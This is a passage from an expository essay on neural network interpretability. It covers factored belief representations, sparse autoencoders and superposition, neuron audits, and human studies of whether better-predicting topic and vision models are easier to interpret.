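- factored: (d₁ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1) numbers

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether networks learn joint or factored representations. They ran five hidden processes in parallel, three versions of Mess3 and two of Bloch Walk. Each process emitted a symbol, and the researchers encoded each combination of five symbols as a single token, numbered from 0 to 431. Nothing in the data indicated that a token such as 347 stood for five separate symbols. Each process's space has three dimensions, so a joint representation would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and a factored one in 5 × 2 = 10.

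Before training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations. After training, 11 did, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. A network with 480 dimensions, enough for a joint representation, also factored its beliefs, so the result doesn't depend on the first network having only 120. Changing one hidden process while keeping the other four fixed showed that each had its own directions in the representation, with little overlap. The network also factored its beliefs when the five processes formed a chain in which each depended on the ones before it.

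Factoring makes a representation much easier to study, because a researcher can plot five two-dimensional pictures, one for each process, instead of interpreting 242 dimensions at once. But the parts may not be interpretable. Bloch Walk, for example, has no finite set of hidden states. Its shortest description comes from quantum mechanics, and the summaries an ideal predictor needs are points on a disc. Unlike the triangle for Mess3, a disc has no corners that could be labeled as certainty about a particular hidden state.

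Factoring doesn't reduce accuracy in these cases, so they don't show whether networks factor because it predicts well or because they are biased towards separate parts. To test this, Shai and colleagues replaced some of the tokens with random ones, which links the beliefs about the five processes. If a token would be very surprising coming from one process, it is probably noise, and the predictor should give it less weight when updating beliefs about the other four as well. Separate beliefs cannot represent these links, so a factored representation predicts worse than a joint one.

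The networks still factored their representations into separate parts, even though a joint representation would have predicted better throughout. At every noise level, including when noise affected half of all tokens, the representations shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5% noise, they stayed close to that size. With more noise, the networks slowly added dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy. The early tendency to represent the parts separately therefore came from the learner, not from optimal prediction.

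The nature of this preference is less certain. The belief about each process is a sum of entries in the joint belief, so a network might learn the separate beliefs first simply because they account for most of the reduction in loss, and learn the links between them later. The output step may also encourage factoring. When the processes are independent, the log probability of a token is the sum of five terms, one for each process, and the softmax takes scores that can be built by adding such terms.

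How neatly a network separates the parts evidently depends on its architecture too. Recurrent networks with 32 units also used about 10 dimensions, but those with 64 units used about 16, and the LSTM, another recurrent design, spread its activations out more even with 32 units. All of these networks still used far fewer dimensions than a joint representation needs.

### Parts that influence each other

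In most real systems, the parts affect each other. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, studied pairs of "agents", simple random processes with memory that each take the other's output as input. They proved that an observer who sees both outputs and starts with independent beliefs about the two agents can keep those beliefs separate indefinitely. Similarly, someone who hears both sides of a phone call can form a separate impression of each speaker, even though each responds to the other.

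Linear probes recovered both sets of beliefs from a trained transformer almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992. To test whether the network used these beliefs, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced its belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those an ideal predictor would make with the new belief. But such replacements did not work well for every process they tried.

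The number of dimensions saved by keeping beliefs separate grows quickly with the number of agents. In a version of the game "telephone", up to five agents in a ring pass messages along, and each agent needs eight dimensions. Five agents therefore need 40 dimensions if their beliefs are separate and 59,048 if they are joint. The joint beliefs vary very little along most of those dimensions, but accounting for 95% of their variation would still take 124, about 11 times as many as for the separate beliefs. With three or more agents, the trained networks matched the number for separate beliefs to within one dimension.

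Hiding one agent's outputs removes this advantage. In the phone call, a listener who hears only one speaker has to guess what the other is saying, so the listener's impressions of the two become linked. In one set of two-agent processes, an ideal predictor needed eight dimensions when it saw both agents' outputs and about 22 when it saw only one agent's. Trained networks used 16 dimensions on average in the first case and 27 in the second, and they used more in the second case in all ten comparisons. Whether a representation splits into separate parts can therefore depend on which data the network receives, even when the underlying process is the same.

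Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any process that produces two sequences can be described as two agents in a feedback loop, so finding separate "agents" in a network isn't evidence that two real agents produced the data. The same process may also divide into parts in several ways, and the researchers leave open which division a transformer will tend to learn. This is the problem of Alice and Bob again. Separate parts are easier to examine than entangled ones, but they may not be the parts that people would choose.

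### When nobody knows the answer in advance

These experiments all used small artificial processes, usually with a few hidden states in each part. The researchers knew the correct belief states beforehand, so they could fit a probe to them. For natural language, nobody can calculate the ideal belief states or say which hidden states to look for.

Balcells and colleagues tested six existing language models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had not been trained on these processes, 30 of which the researchers had designed themselves. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes at the best layer recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the activations were more informative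 about the beliefs than the correct next-letter probabilities were.

Part of that high score is misleading, because probes also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended at most on the previous one. They would therefore have fit the activations fairly well even if the models did no long-range tracking. Replacing a model's belief state with another shifted its predictions to match, while inserting a random one did not. But Balcells and colleagues say this effect might come only from the next-letter probabilities, which are part of a belief state. They also chose processes with fairly predictable output and distinctive belief states, so the results may not hold for other processes.

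In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in ordinary text without knowing in advance what those states were. Levinson started with 16,384 sparse autoencoder features of the language model Gemma-2-9B, grouped features that pointed in related directions, and found 13 groups whose combined activity formed a triangle or a tetrahedron. But a triangle can also appear when three features respond to different contexts, without any intermediate beliefs. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed for points near the corners, for points in the interior, or for both. None of the three control groups, made from randomly chosen features, passed either test.

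The most promising group had three corners that seemed to represent the third, first and second person. Only this group both passed a predictive test and scored higher than all the control groups on a second test, in which Levinson pushed the model towards a corner and checked whether the text it wrote changed accordingly. However, the label for the second-person corner did not fit well enough for another language model to recognise matching text, even though most of the examples near a corner were near that one. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

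The labels were also a poor guide to which groups were predictive. Levinson had a language model describe each corner in 20 separate rounds. Only one group had consistent descriptions for at least two corners. Those descriptions concerned whether a text was instructional, promotional or metadata, and the group failed both predictive tests. One of the two groups that passed both tests had inconsistent descriptions for at least one corner.

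## Do language models trained to predict text learn concepts that people can name?

Levinson had to look for belief states in ordinary text without knowing the hidden states behind it. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, instead assume that text comes from a set of hidden concepts and work out what a perfect predictor of the next token would have to represent. They conclude that a language model's last layer is approximately a linear function of the log probabilities of the concepts, given the text so far. If they are right, simple readouts should be able to extract the concepts.

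### Text generated from concepts

In their model, a combination of concepts c produces both the context x, which is the text so far, and the next token y. Each concept has a limited number of values, such as singular and plural, and the concepts can influence each other in any way. Given the concepts, the context and the next token are independent:

p(x, y) = Σ_c p(c) × p(x | c) × p(y | c)

Earlier models of this kind assumed that one can always recover the concepts from the text. Liu and colleagues drop this assumption because a writer's tone or intention may not be clear from the words.

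As before, f(x) is the last layer's representation, a list of M numbers, and g(y) is the network's output vector for token y. The derivation has four steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y) for every combination c.
2. The left-hand side does not depend on c, so we can average the right-hand side over all combinations, giving each the weight p(c | y).
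3. The network computes log p(y | x) as f(x)·g(y) minus a term that is the same for every token. Subtracting the equation for a reference token y₀ removes that term.
4. Each token y now gives one linear equation for f(x), so M suitable tokens determine its M numbers.

The result is

f(x) = A × log p(c | x) + b − remainder

Here log p(c | x) is a list with one entry for each combination of concepts, A is a matrix and b is constant. The remainder comes from the last term in step 1. Liu and colleagues use three conditions to solve for f(x) and to make the remainder small:

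- Diversity: there are M + 1 tokens whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, as in the theorem about networks with equal predictions.
- Total variation: each of these tokens implies almost the same distribution over concepts as y₀ does. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It has to shrink faster than 1/|log ε|, where ε is the probability that the concepts differ from the most likely combination, given the context and the next token.
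- Coverage: in any given context, replacing y₀ with one of the other tokens changes the log probability of each combination by at most a small amount δ.

The remainder for each token is then at most about 2 × (total variation distance) × |log ε| + δ, which tends to zero as ε and δ do.

A small remainder is not enough, however, because the conditions that make it small also shrink the term that contains the concepts. Suppose the only concept is whether a noun is singular or plural, and both are equally common. For two equally common tokens, the probability of "plural" is 0.51 given one and 0.49 given the other, so their total variation distance is 0.02. The table compares the term containing the concept with the actual difference between the tokens' natural log probabilities.

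| Probability of "plural", given the context | Concept term | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0081 | 0.0080 |
| 0.9 | 0.044 | 0.032 |
| 0.9999 | 0.184 | 0.040 |

The two nearly agree when the context leaves the concept uncertain. But the theorem is about contexts that make the concept almost certain, and there the supposedly negligible remainder is more than three times as large as the quantity it is compared with. Solving for f(x) rescales both by the same factor, so the remainder is still too large to ignore.

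If the diversity condition holds, an optimal predictor's last layer depends on the context only through the probabilities of the concepts. This conclusion is weaker, but it follows exactly from the model and needs no other condition. Experiments have to determine whether the relationship is close to linear in real language models.

### Probes, directions and tests on real models

A linear probe for a concept such as "plural" fits weights w and a constant k so that

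log [p(plural | x) / p(singular | x)] ≈ w·f(x) + k

This works well if the log probabilities of the concept are linear in the representation, as in the theorem. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a cruder version for a network with three neurons. Averaging the activations over many contexts about cats might give (0.8, 0, 0.35), which defines a direction. To score a new activation, one multiplies each of its values by the matching number in this direction and adds the products. An activation of (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) scores 0.79, while (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08 and probably has little to do with cats.

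The theorem would also explain why the representations of "man" and "woman" differ in nearly the same way as those of "king" and "queen". In both pairs, the log probabilities change mainly for gender, so the representation should move in the same direction. Adding that direction to an activation should change the gender and leave the other concepts unchanged. Researchers call this steering, and they had found that it often works before the theorem was proved.

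Liu and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. Three binary concepts, each influencing the next, generated up to 24 binary observations, and a network learned to predict one observation from the others. A linear classifier recovered the concepts from the network's representation more accurately when there were more observations, because these provided more information about the concepts. Linear classifiers also worked in simulations with four to eight concepts and various patterns of influence between them.

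Nobody can list all the concepts in real text, so the test has to be indirect. Liu and colleagues used 27 contrasts compiled by Park and colleagues, each between inputs that differ in one binary concept. For each contrast, they calculated the direction from one side to the other and trained a linear classifier to tell the sides apart. The theorem implies that a concept's classifier should line up with that concept's direction but not with the other 26. A table of all comparisons should therefore have values near 1 on the diagonal and smaller values elsewhere. The Llama 2 and Pythia models showed this pattern, and the results for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were also consistent with the theorem.

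On its own, this pattern is fairly weak evidence. A classifier trained to separate two groups will tend to point from one to the other regardless of what the network has learned. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.02, so small values away from the diagonal are not surprising. The comparison also provides little information about log probabilities, which are the subject of the theorem.

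Other work provides much more evidence for linear representations. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some concepts correspond to directions, from a strong form, in which all do. Probing and steering have worked across many models, which supports the weak form, but researchers have found enough exceptions to make the strong form doubtful.

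### Where the human concepts come from

Liu and colleagues' proof doesn't require people to be able to interpret the latent variables in their model, although they call these variables "human-interpretable concepts". Suppose the concepts are "plural" and "animal". Someone could replace "animal" with a variable that is true when exactly one of the two holds, as it is for "dog" and "tables" but not for "dogs" or "table". This only relabels the four combinations, so the log probabilities are the same but in a different order. The theorem applies equally to both descriptions, although only the first is natural to people.

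The independence assumption also makes it unlikely that all the concepts have names, because it requires them to account for everything the context reveals about the next token. If a text repeats a phone number given earlier, the concepts have to include the digits, and if it quotes a poem, they have to include the poem and the current position in it. A complete list would therefore contain many things that people wouldn't ordinarily call concepts.

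The theorem also does not guarantee that all the concepts are recoverable. Twenty binary concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, and a last layer with 4,096 numbers cannot preserve an arbitrary list of that length. The matrix A therefore loses information, and which concepts survive depends on how much they affect the tokens. The surviving concepts may be mixed across the units, in which case a probe can recover them even though no single unit represents any of them.

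The result also applies only to the last layer. Liu and colleagues note that linear representations often appear in the middle layers and sometimes weaken towards the output, so the theorem cannot explain much of the evidence that motivated it.

### Superposition

The right rotation might separate mixed units so that each feature has its own neuron, but only if there are no more features than neurons. Under the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues developed with small toy models, networks store many more features than they have neurons by giving the features directions that are not perpendicular. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) names two requirements for this: only a few features can be active at once, and the network has to tolerate some interference between them.

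Five concepts can share two neurons in this way, an example that Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* also uses. The five directions are 72 degrees apart around a circle, in the order dog, violin, tax, snow, bread. The network adds the directions of the concepts present. To read a concept back, it takes the dot product of the total with that concept's direction, and treats the concept as present if the result is above 0.5.

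| Present | dog | violin | tax | snow | bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| dog and violin | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| dog and tax | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A single concept causes no confusion, and neither do two neighbours on the circle. But "dog" and "tax" together look like "violin", because they partly cancel and their sum points in the direction for "violin", which lies between them.

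Sharing neurons causes few errors when concepts rarely occur together. If each of the five concepts is independently present in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together in only 0.1% of inputs, and half of the possible pairs cause no error. A network that gave each neuron to one concept could represent only two of the five, and would miss at least one of the other three in about 3% of inputs. Sharing is therefore much better for prediction. But if each concept were present in 30% of inputs, two or more would occur together in 47% of inputs, and sharing would cause frequent errors.

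The neurons in this example are hard to interpret. The first one, which measures the horizontal position, has a positive activation for dogs, violins and bread. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Good prediction doesn't produce interpretable neurons here because the network has more useful things to represent than it has neurons.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) expresses the general situation as a chain, where ≪ means "far fewer than":

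active features ≪ neurons ≪ features ≪ patterns of active features

It also describes an example from Arora and colleagues' 2018 work on word meanings. The vector for "tie" is a sum of several more basic vectors, and the most important ones lie close to words for clothing and words for competition results. People can name both meanings even though the vector for the word mixes them.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. Lecomte and colleagues, cited by Barez and colleagues, showed that such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. Successful probes don't show whether a network uses superposition either, since a concept can have its own direction whether or not the layer represents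 more features than it has neurons.

### How sparse autoencoders separate features

If a layer does contain a few active features out of a large number, it should be possible to find their directions without labels. A sparse autoencoder tries to do so in two stages. Its encoder turns a layer's activations h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. Its decoder then adds up one direction for each nonzero entry, scaled by the size of the entry, to produce a reconstruction ĥ. The standard version learns by minimising

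loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises large or numerous entries, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The directions normally have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking the entries and lengthening the directions.

In the five-concept example, the direction for "violin" has coordinates 0.31 and 0.95. A dictionary containing only the two neuron axes can reconstruct it perfectly, but the coefficients add up to 1.26. A dictionary with a separate direction for "violin" needs only one coefficient, equal to 1. Both reconstructions have zero error, so the smaller sum gives the second dictionary the lower loss. If the assumptions about sparsity and linearity hold, the best dictionary over many inputs should contain the directions that the network combines.

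As a side effect, the penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. For a feature with strength 1 that occurs alone, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the estimated strength is 0.9. Newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active features instead of their total strength. For example, top-k autoencoders keep only the k largest entries, and Barez and colleagues report that values of k between 32 and 150 are common.

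Feature absorption is a more serious problem for interpretation, because the sparsity penalty that is supposed to make features interpretable can make them less so. Suppose a network represents a dog by adding two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "animal" and one for "dog". Using a separate feature for each incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same activation with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The autoencoder therefore reduces its penalty if its "dog" feature absorbs the "animal" direction. The remaining "animal" feature may respond to horses and cats but not to dogs. Someone who looked only at the examples that activate it would probably call it "animal" and wrongly predict that it responds to dogs.

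### Are the features the model's own?

The first results were encouraging. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic researchers applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. In a blind comparison, the rater gave the median neuron a score of zero for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it, but gave the median feature found by the autoencoders a high score. Researchers later extracted millions of features from much larger models and found that changing some of these features altered what the models wrote.

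There are so many features that researchers have to automate the ratings. Typically, one language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes an explanation of the feature. Looking only at the strongest activations can make a feature seem more specific than it is. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no evident connection to religion.

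A good interpretability rating doesn't show that a feature reflects something the network has learned. Researchers have fitted sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights and found that the usual overall measures often don't distinguish these models from trained ones, possibly because the text itself consists of many sparse patterns, which a random network largely preserves. If a word occurs in recognisable contexts, a feature that responds to it will be easy to explain even in a network that cannot predict anything. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but an average interpretability score does not show which ones.

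The features that sparse autoencoders find also vary between runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared between runs. Top-k autoencoders varied more between runs than those with the standard sparsity penalty. These results suggest that either the network has no single true list of features or the method doesn't find it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

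Many of the features in a dictionary may not be useful. Barez and colleagues report that in a poorly tuned dictionary, between 10% and 50% of features hardly ever activate, and others duplicate each other. Better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably improve results when researchers use the features for other tasks.

Liu and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features with linear probes for their 27 concepts. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on the last layers of three Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each concept, they found the autoencoder feature whose activation correlated best with the probe's estimate. The correlations were below 0.8 for all four kinds, where 1 is a perfect match. Their own design, which also encourages features to share structure, had the highest correlations.

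This measure assumes the probe is right, and its labels come from the same small set of contrasts. Still, it suggests that an autoencoder, which is trained without concept labels, captures a concept only approximately.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that sparse autoencoders had been largely unnecessary. Cammarata had helped to popularise the idea of polysemantic neurons, but now thinks that researchers misread the evidence for it. A well-known neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V-shaped contours, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction.

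*I Can See Everything*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the essay's main figures from Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about nine in ten poles have one main function, often along with minor related ones. Another 7% have two related functions, and Cammarata cannot yet explain the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model.

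Cammarata attributes the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron acquires new uses related to its old ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses that looked like random characters. When decoded, the addresses contained words with "pr". Both neurons would look polysemantic to someone who didn't know the connection.

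If this is right, individual units in language models are much more interpretable than the superposition hypothesis suggests. But Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and different standards. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's idea of a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The chain of associations behind the "diy" neuron makes sense once someone has explained it, but a person who knew only about "iy" and "diy" might not have predicted the next step. In a stricter audit, people would use each explanation to predict the neuron's response to new text.

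Nanda also objects that understanding a neuron's main function doesn't fully explain how the network uses it. The neuron may have a different effect in combination with others. That would matter less for showing that a model has a certain concept than for showing that it doesn't use the concept in some unexpected way.

### From mechanisms to descriptions

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have become less interested in explaining networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. This has proved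 difficult, and the team now prioritizes work that should help with safety within 18 months.

By contrast, Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving workable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These tools are becoming more important because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

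The Jacobian lens is one of the simpler tools for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Averaging these tables over many positions in a text gives a single linear map for each layer, which turns that layer's activations into a list of related tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add mostly noise to the average, so they grouped similar activations, fitted a separate map to each group and learned how much weight to give each map. The combined map is still linear, and in their tests it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than the original lens did.

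A tool of this kind outputs words, so people don't have to label a dictionary of unnamed features, as they do with a sparse autoencoder. But this also means it will produce words for an activation even if no word describes it well.

More elaborate tools train a language model, usually one that starts as a copy of the model under study, to describe that model's activations. Barez and colleagues cite two results that call for caution. Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations and asked them to predict what the model would do in altered circumstances. These agents did no better than agents given only the transcript. Li and colleagues found that a system can do well on standard tests of such descriptions without access to the activations. A fluent, plausible description may therefore come from the text the model was reading, or from general knowledge about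 language models, rather than from the activations it is supposed to describe.

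## Are better predictors easier for people to interpret?

A test on a single model can show that people understand its features, but not whether their understanding is related to how well the model predicts. To find that out, researchers have to test people on several models, some of which predict better than others. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues did this with topic models, a popular tool for exploring large collections of text.

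### Topic models and intruders

A topic model summarises documents with latent variables called topics. Each topic is a probability distribution over words, and each document is a mixture of topics. One topic learned from the *New York Times* gave high probability to "play", "film", "movie", "theater" and "director", although the training data had no subject labels. To predict the words of a document, the model weights the topics by their share of it:

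P(word | document) = Σₖ P(topic k | document) × P(word | topic k)

Suppose a document is 70% film and 30% business, and "ticket" has a probability of 0.01 in the film topic and 0.002 in the business topic. The model then gives "ticket" a probability of 0.0076.

Chang and colleagues compared three topic models. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) fits each document's mixture of topics separately. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes that the mixtures come from a common distribution in which topics are nearly independent. The correlated topic model also assumes a common distribution but allows topics to be correlated, so that an article about genetics is more likely to be partly about medicine. The researchers trained each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and on 10,000 Wikipedia articles, keeping a fifth of the articles for testing.

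They then devised two tests for people. In word intrusion, the original odd-one-out test, participants see a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another, and try to pick out the intruder. Most people quickly pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If the topic makes no sense, they have to guess. One topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight participants took "taxis" for the intruder, although it belonged to the topic.

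Topic intrusion tests whether the model assigns topics to documents as people would. Participants see a document's title and opening, along with four topics, each shown as a list of eight words. Three are the topics to which the model assigns the largest shares of the document. The fourth, the intruder, has a small share, and participants try to pick it out. The score is the logarithm of the intruder's share minus the logarithm of the chosen topic's share. Finding the intruder scores 0. If the intruder has a share of 0.1% and someone picks a topic with 10%, the score is −4.6. Scores were high for the article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, and low for the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

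The table shows how well the models predicted. The first number is the average log loss per word, in natural logarithms. The second is the average rank of the words that occurred, with the vocabulary ordered from most to least probable under the model. Lower is better for both.

| Articles and number of topics | LDA | Correlated topic model | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 50 | 7.321 / 784 | 7.334 / 789 | 7.338 / 796 |
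| *New York Times*, 100 | 7.276 / 778 | 7.265 / 762 | 7.283 / 785 |
| *New York Times*, 150 | 7.248 / 777 | 7.247 / 756 | 7.238 / 770 |
| Wikipedia, 50 | 7.526 / 962 | 7.533 / 937 | 7.538 / 976 |
| Wikipedia, 100 | 7.463 / 936 | 7.439 / 880 | 7.475 / 952 |
| Wikipedia, 150 | 7.427 / 930 | 7.387 / 852 | 7.436 / 945 |

The correlated topic model had the lowest loss in three of the six rows and the best rank in five, but it generally did worst in both human tests. LDA did best at word intrusion in most cases. More topics lowered the loss, but people tended to find fewer of the intruders, perhaps because the topics became too fine-grained.

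Chang and colleagues suggest that the correlated topic model did badly because the intruder sometimes came from a closely related topic. For example, if a hospital topic often occurs alongside an insurance topic, "premium" is harder to spot as an intruder among hospital words than "goalkeeper" would be. The hospital topic might then score low even though its own words fit together well.

The topic intrusion score has a similar problem. If the model had given the intruder a share of 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the same wrong answer would have scored −6.9. A model that assigns more extreme shares therefore scores worse even when people make the same choices.

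The differences in prediction were also small. In the row with the largest gap between LDA and the correlated topic model, the correlated topic model gave the words that occurred a probability only about 4% higher on average. Chang and colleagues estimated each test document's topic mixture from the document itself before scoring its words, so the measure partly reflects how closely a model can fit words it has already seen. Their result shows that a slightly better score of this kind can come with topics that people find harder to understand, but it is little evidence of what would happen with a much better predictor.

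### Arguments over the test

Developers of topic models mostly responded by replacing log loss with automated coherence scores, which measure how much more often a topic's main words occur near each other than expected by chance. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers on newer neural topic models and found that none had tested coherence on people.

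They therefore ran human tests on LDA and two neural models. One of the neural models had a clearly higher automated score than the others. People were somewhat better at spotting an inserted word that didn't belong in that model's topics, but they rated LDA's topics higher. Even the best automated scores showed a difference between models about a fifth of the time when the human results showed none.

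Hoyle and colleagues also calculated that a reliable comparison needs at least 15 participants per topic, so the eight in the 2009 study were too few. They found that sensible topics can fail the intrusion test. One topic consisted of "bedroom", "room", "bath", "taxes", "year", "market", "listed", "kitchen", "broker" and "weeks". Only 23% of participants found the intruder, barely more than the 17% expected from guessing. These words are typical of the property listings in the *New York Times*, and anyone who knew that could name the topic at once. The topic is also useful for prediction because its words occur together in that newspaper.

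Word intrusion and automated coherence still sometimes disagree when the participants are specialists. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, where they gave philosophy students topics from 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science. They also added a test in which participants see eight words and say whether the words come from one topic or two. A model with ten nearly identical topics could pass the intrusion test but would fail this one.

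*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that is closer to how people work with topics. Participants read seven documents and 15 words from a topic, write a label, and then judge how well seven more documents fit it. This measures whether people can predict when a category applies, which a list of words can't measure. LDA did at least as well as two more recent models. For Wikipedia articles, agreement between participants about which documents fitted was 0.71 for LDA and 0.55 and 0.57 for the others, where 1 is perfect agreement. For summaries of US bills, it was between 0.31 and 0.37 for all three. These averages are rough because they cover only eight topics per model in each collection.

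The later work mainly compares human judgments with coherence scores or with other human judgments. It casts doubt on how well the 2009 tests measured understanding, but it doesn't show that the models with lower log loss were more interpretable.

### Nine vision models

The same question arises for neural networks, where the differences in performance are much larger. Bau and colleagues concluded from their rotation experiment that neither interpretability nor accuracy guarantees the other, so researchers must measure them separately. The two could still rise together in practice. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives two reasons to expect this. Models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and larger models have more units, so they may need less superposition.

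Zimmermann and colleagues tested nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. For each question, participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then said which of two new images would activate it more. The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed its quality checks.

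Participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, against 50% by chance. The models' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate models were no easier to understand. Participants scored no higher on any model than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. They also scored no higher on models whose decisions were more like people's. Their scores were lower for every model when synthetic images designed to activate the unit replaced the photographs, and these scores seemed to fall as the models' accuracy rose.

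A score of 80% also overstates how interpretable the units are. The standard task used two new images from among those that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder by using less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Performance fell sharply, and with synthetic images it fell almost to chance. Paulo and Belrose found a milder effect in their odd-one-out test on a language model, where people were right 78% of the time for the strongest activations, compared with 65% overall. People may recognise what activates a feature most strongly without being able to predict its ordinary behaviour.

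### Replacing the participants

Nine models are too few to detect a moderate relationship, and testing people on hundreds of models would be extremely expensive. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a 2024 follow-up by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, automated the same task. Their program uses a measure of visual similarity fitted to human judgments to calculate how much more each new image resembles the strongly activating images than the weakly activating ones. It chooses the image with the larger difference. A unit's score is the average probability that the program assigns to the right answer over 20 questions.

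These scores correlated with the human results at 0.98 across models and 0.80 across units. The program also picked out units that people had not yet seen and correctly predicted which ones they would find easy or hard.

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 models. More accurate models tended to have units that were less interpretable, with a correlation of roughly −0.5 between accuracy and the average score. The differences were modest, with averages ranging from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet again had the highest. Much of the variation came from how many nearly uninterpretable units a model had, while the most interpretable units scored similarly across models.

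This is much stronger statistical evidence than the 2023 comparison, but any flaws in the original task also affect the score. The score also favours visual resemblance, so a unit that responds to the colour blue will score well, while one that responds to musical instruments might score badly because a drum doesn't look much like a violin, even though people could easily name what the unit responds to.

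### What people can guess without understanding

Colin and colleagues found a problem with the two-image task: people scored above chance even with images that contained almost no information about what the unit responded to. They repeated the task for two of the nine models, but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. People should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

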